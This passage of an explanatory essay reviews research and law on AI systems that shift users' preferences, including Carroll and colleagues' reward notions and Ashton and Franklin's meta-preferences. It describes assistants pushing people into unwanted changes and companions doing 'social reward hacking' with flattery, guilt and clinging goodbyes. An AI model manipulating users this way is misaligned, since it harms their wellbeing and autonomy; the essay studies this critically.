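The last two look for a standard outside any one moment. *Privileged reward* uses a single view that the designer considers correct, which could be what the person would think if she were free of bias. *ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, requires that every view the person could come to hold rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".)

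One of their test cases, the "writer's curse", adapts an example of Parfit's. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't trying to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. The table gives the best policy under each notion for Derek and for Bob, who initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories.

| Notion | Derek, the would-be poet | Bob and the conspiracy theories |
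|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Shows them every time |
| Myopic reward | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves him alone |
| Initial reward | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Pushes him until the last step, then stops | Shows them every time |
| Natural shifts reward | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
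| Privileged reward | Depends on the view chosen | Depends on the view chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Initial reward can favor changing a person's preferences even though it ignores their later views. Every year Derek spends writing scores highly under his original ambition, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him at it, even though becoming a poet destroys that ambition and he would now rate each step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

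The policy under final reward is odder. The assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he hated. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues consider final reward similar to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which a person judges a reply after reading all of it.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in both cases without the designer having to choose the right view. They avoid it by doing nothing, which has a drawback in a third example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Under both notions, the trainer doesn't nudge her, so she stays on the sofa.

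Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. In both, the system can move a person from objecting to its influence to welcoming it. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on this structure has to treat them alike. The cases differ in how exercise and conspiracy theories affect a person's life, which the model leaves out. Nadia's year could fit the same structure, and her friends and the app's developer would probably disagree about whether she resembles Diana or Bob.

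### Why caution leads to doing nothing

In symbols, a policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where θ is a view the person could come to hold, EU_θ is the total score she would expect to give under that view, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then chooses, from the policies that pass, one that couldn't be better by any view without being worse by another. Each view compares the policy only with doing nothing, so nobody has to decide whether 3 points from the earlier Nadia outweigh 2 from the later one. Most of the other notions add up scores across time, and some of them, such as real-time reward, also assume that scores from different selves are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute.

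Suppose an assistant could suggest more evenings with the companion, suggest a Sunday lunch with Nadia's friends, or say nothing, which scores 0. The earlier Nadia rates the extra evenings at −3 and the lunch at +2. The later Nadia rates them at +3 and +1. The assistant suggests the lunch because it is the only option that both rate above 0. But if the later Nadia has come to find lunches tiring and rates this one at −1, neither suggestion is rated above 0 by both, so the assistant says nothing. The more a person could change, the more sets of preferences a suggestion has to satisfy, and the fewer suggestions the assistant may make.

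Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk causing undesirable influence or are so restrictive that inaction is often the only acceptable policy. When no action is acceptable, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

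Their finding is a convincing warning against relying on any one formula. Like the earlier models, it provides little evidence of how often the failures would occur, because Carroll and colleagues chose the scores and assumed the system knows exactly how people's views change. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for real products, because a feed has to show something and a companion has to reply. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to pick default content for the feed, and they call their choice somewhat arbitrary.

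### Asking people what they want to want

None of the eight notions lets a person say directly which changes in herself she would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender has to know this. A meta-preference is a preference about another preference:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
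|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel that way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes she didn't | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ashton and Franklin object to judging a shift in preferences only by what would have happened without the system, because people also have wishes about their own tastes. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which is a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself, which is a guilty hatred. People can also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that slowly changed his taste would benefit him, but penalising every departure from how his tastes would have developed without it would discourage that change.

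People also care how a change comes about. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning or experience, and object to manipulation, which Ashton and Franklin describe as a deliberate change by someone else without permission. Ashton and Franklin think manipulation can be open, though some writers hold that it has to be hidden. Companions that respond to a goodbye by clinging support Ashton and Franklin's view, since a user can see what the companion is doing and still feel too guilty to leave.

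They propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user should ask her first. Film ratings already give viewers a similar warning, though about a film's content rather than its effect on them. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it infers that a user loves 1970s musicals, she could reply that she watched three with her mother and doesn't want more.

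Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that a system could change the meta-preferences too. When Nadia first installed the app, she might have said she never wanted to prefer it to her friends. A year later she might say she is glad she does, and the app could then encourage the preference with her permission. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them. The app could keep to her original answer, but that would restore the earlier self's veto and its problems.

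Consent also requires developers to forecast how one item will change one person, which they can't yet do reliably. And companies have a commercial reason not to ask. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that recommender developers have largely dropped people's stated preferences, such as ratings, because these predict behaviour less well. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to predict clicks, but when the item is a guilty pleasure, what a person clicks on differs from what she wishes she wanted.

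### Socioaffective alignment

Examining one preference at a time may miss the effects of a long relationship. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge an AI companion by how it affects the person over the whole relationship. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life influence each other. They say the relationship changes both what the person wants and how she judges whether she is getting it.

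Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A companion would be social reward hacking if it used affection, flattery or guilt to get longer chats or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no attacker to guard against.

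To say what a good relationship would look like, they turn to a psychological theory on which people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, meaning a sense of connection with others. Each need comes with a dilemma:

- Competence raises the question of whether a companion should give people what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit. A system might deliberately make its help slower to get, so that users keep their own skills.
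- Autonomy raises the question of how people can make choices of their own when the companion helps to form their preferences.
- Relatedness raises the question of how to weigh the comfort of a companion against ties with other people.

The third is Nadia's problem. A companion can ease loneliness, so it may partly meet the need for connection. But if it never disagrees or asks for anything, she may get out of practice at compromise, which her friendships require. Lonely people also tend to become more attached to companions, so losing touch with friends could make her rely more on the app and leave her even less time for them.

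This account explains better than the eight formulas why a content user might still be worse off. Its weak point is autonomy, because a standard for harm has to distinguish legitimate changes of preference from undue influence, and Kirk and colleagues accept that this remains hard in practice. The theory also doesn't specify how much connection with other people should count against an evening Nadia enjoys. Kirk and colleagues ask for research with real users over time, and for tools that warn people about patterns in a relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they noticed them. Such a tool could show Nadia how her evenings had changed since last year and leave the judgement to her.

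### What the law asks for

Legislators have regulated choice, disclosure and methods, and have mostly avoided deciding which preferences are legitimate. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their interests and behaviour. The platform doesn't have to make that version the default. A feed of the most popular items would qualify, although it could still change people's tastes.

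The EU's AI Act comes closer to the standard of deception and exploited weakness. It prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. But both prohibitions apply only where the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a change like Nadia's is a harm.

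In the United States, New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours in a long conversation. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar crisis procedures, and disclosure wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break.

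The California bill originally went further towards regulating what companions maximise. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Nadia is an adult who knows that her companion is a machine, so the final law would change little for her. New York's law requires a reminder after three hours, but her evening sessions last only two.
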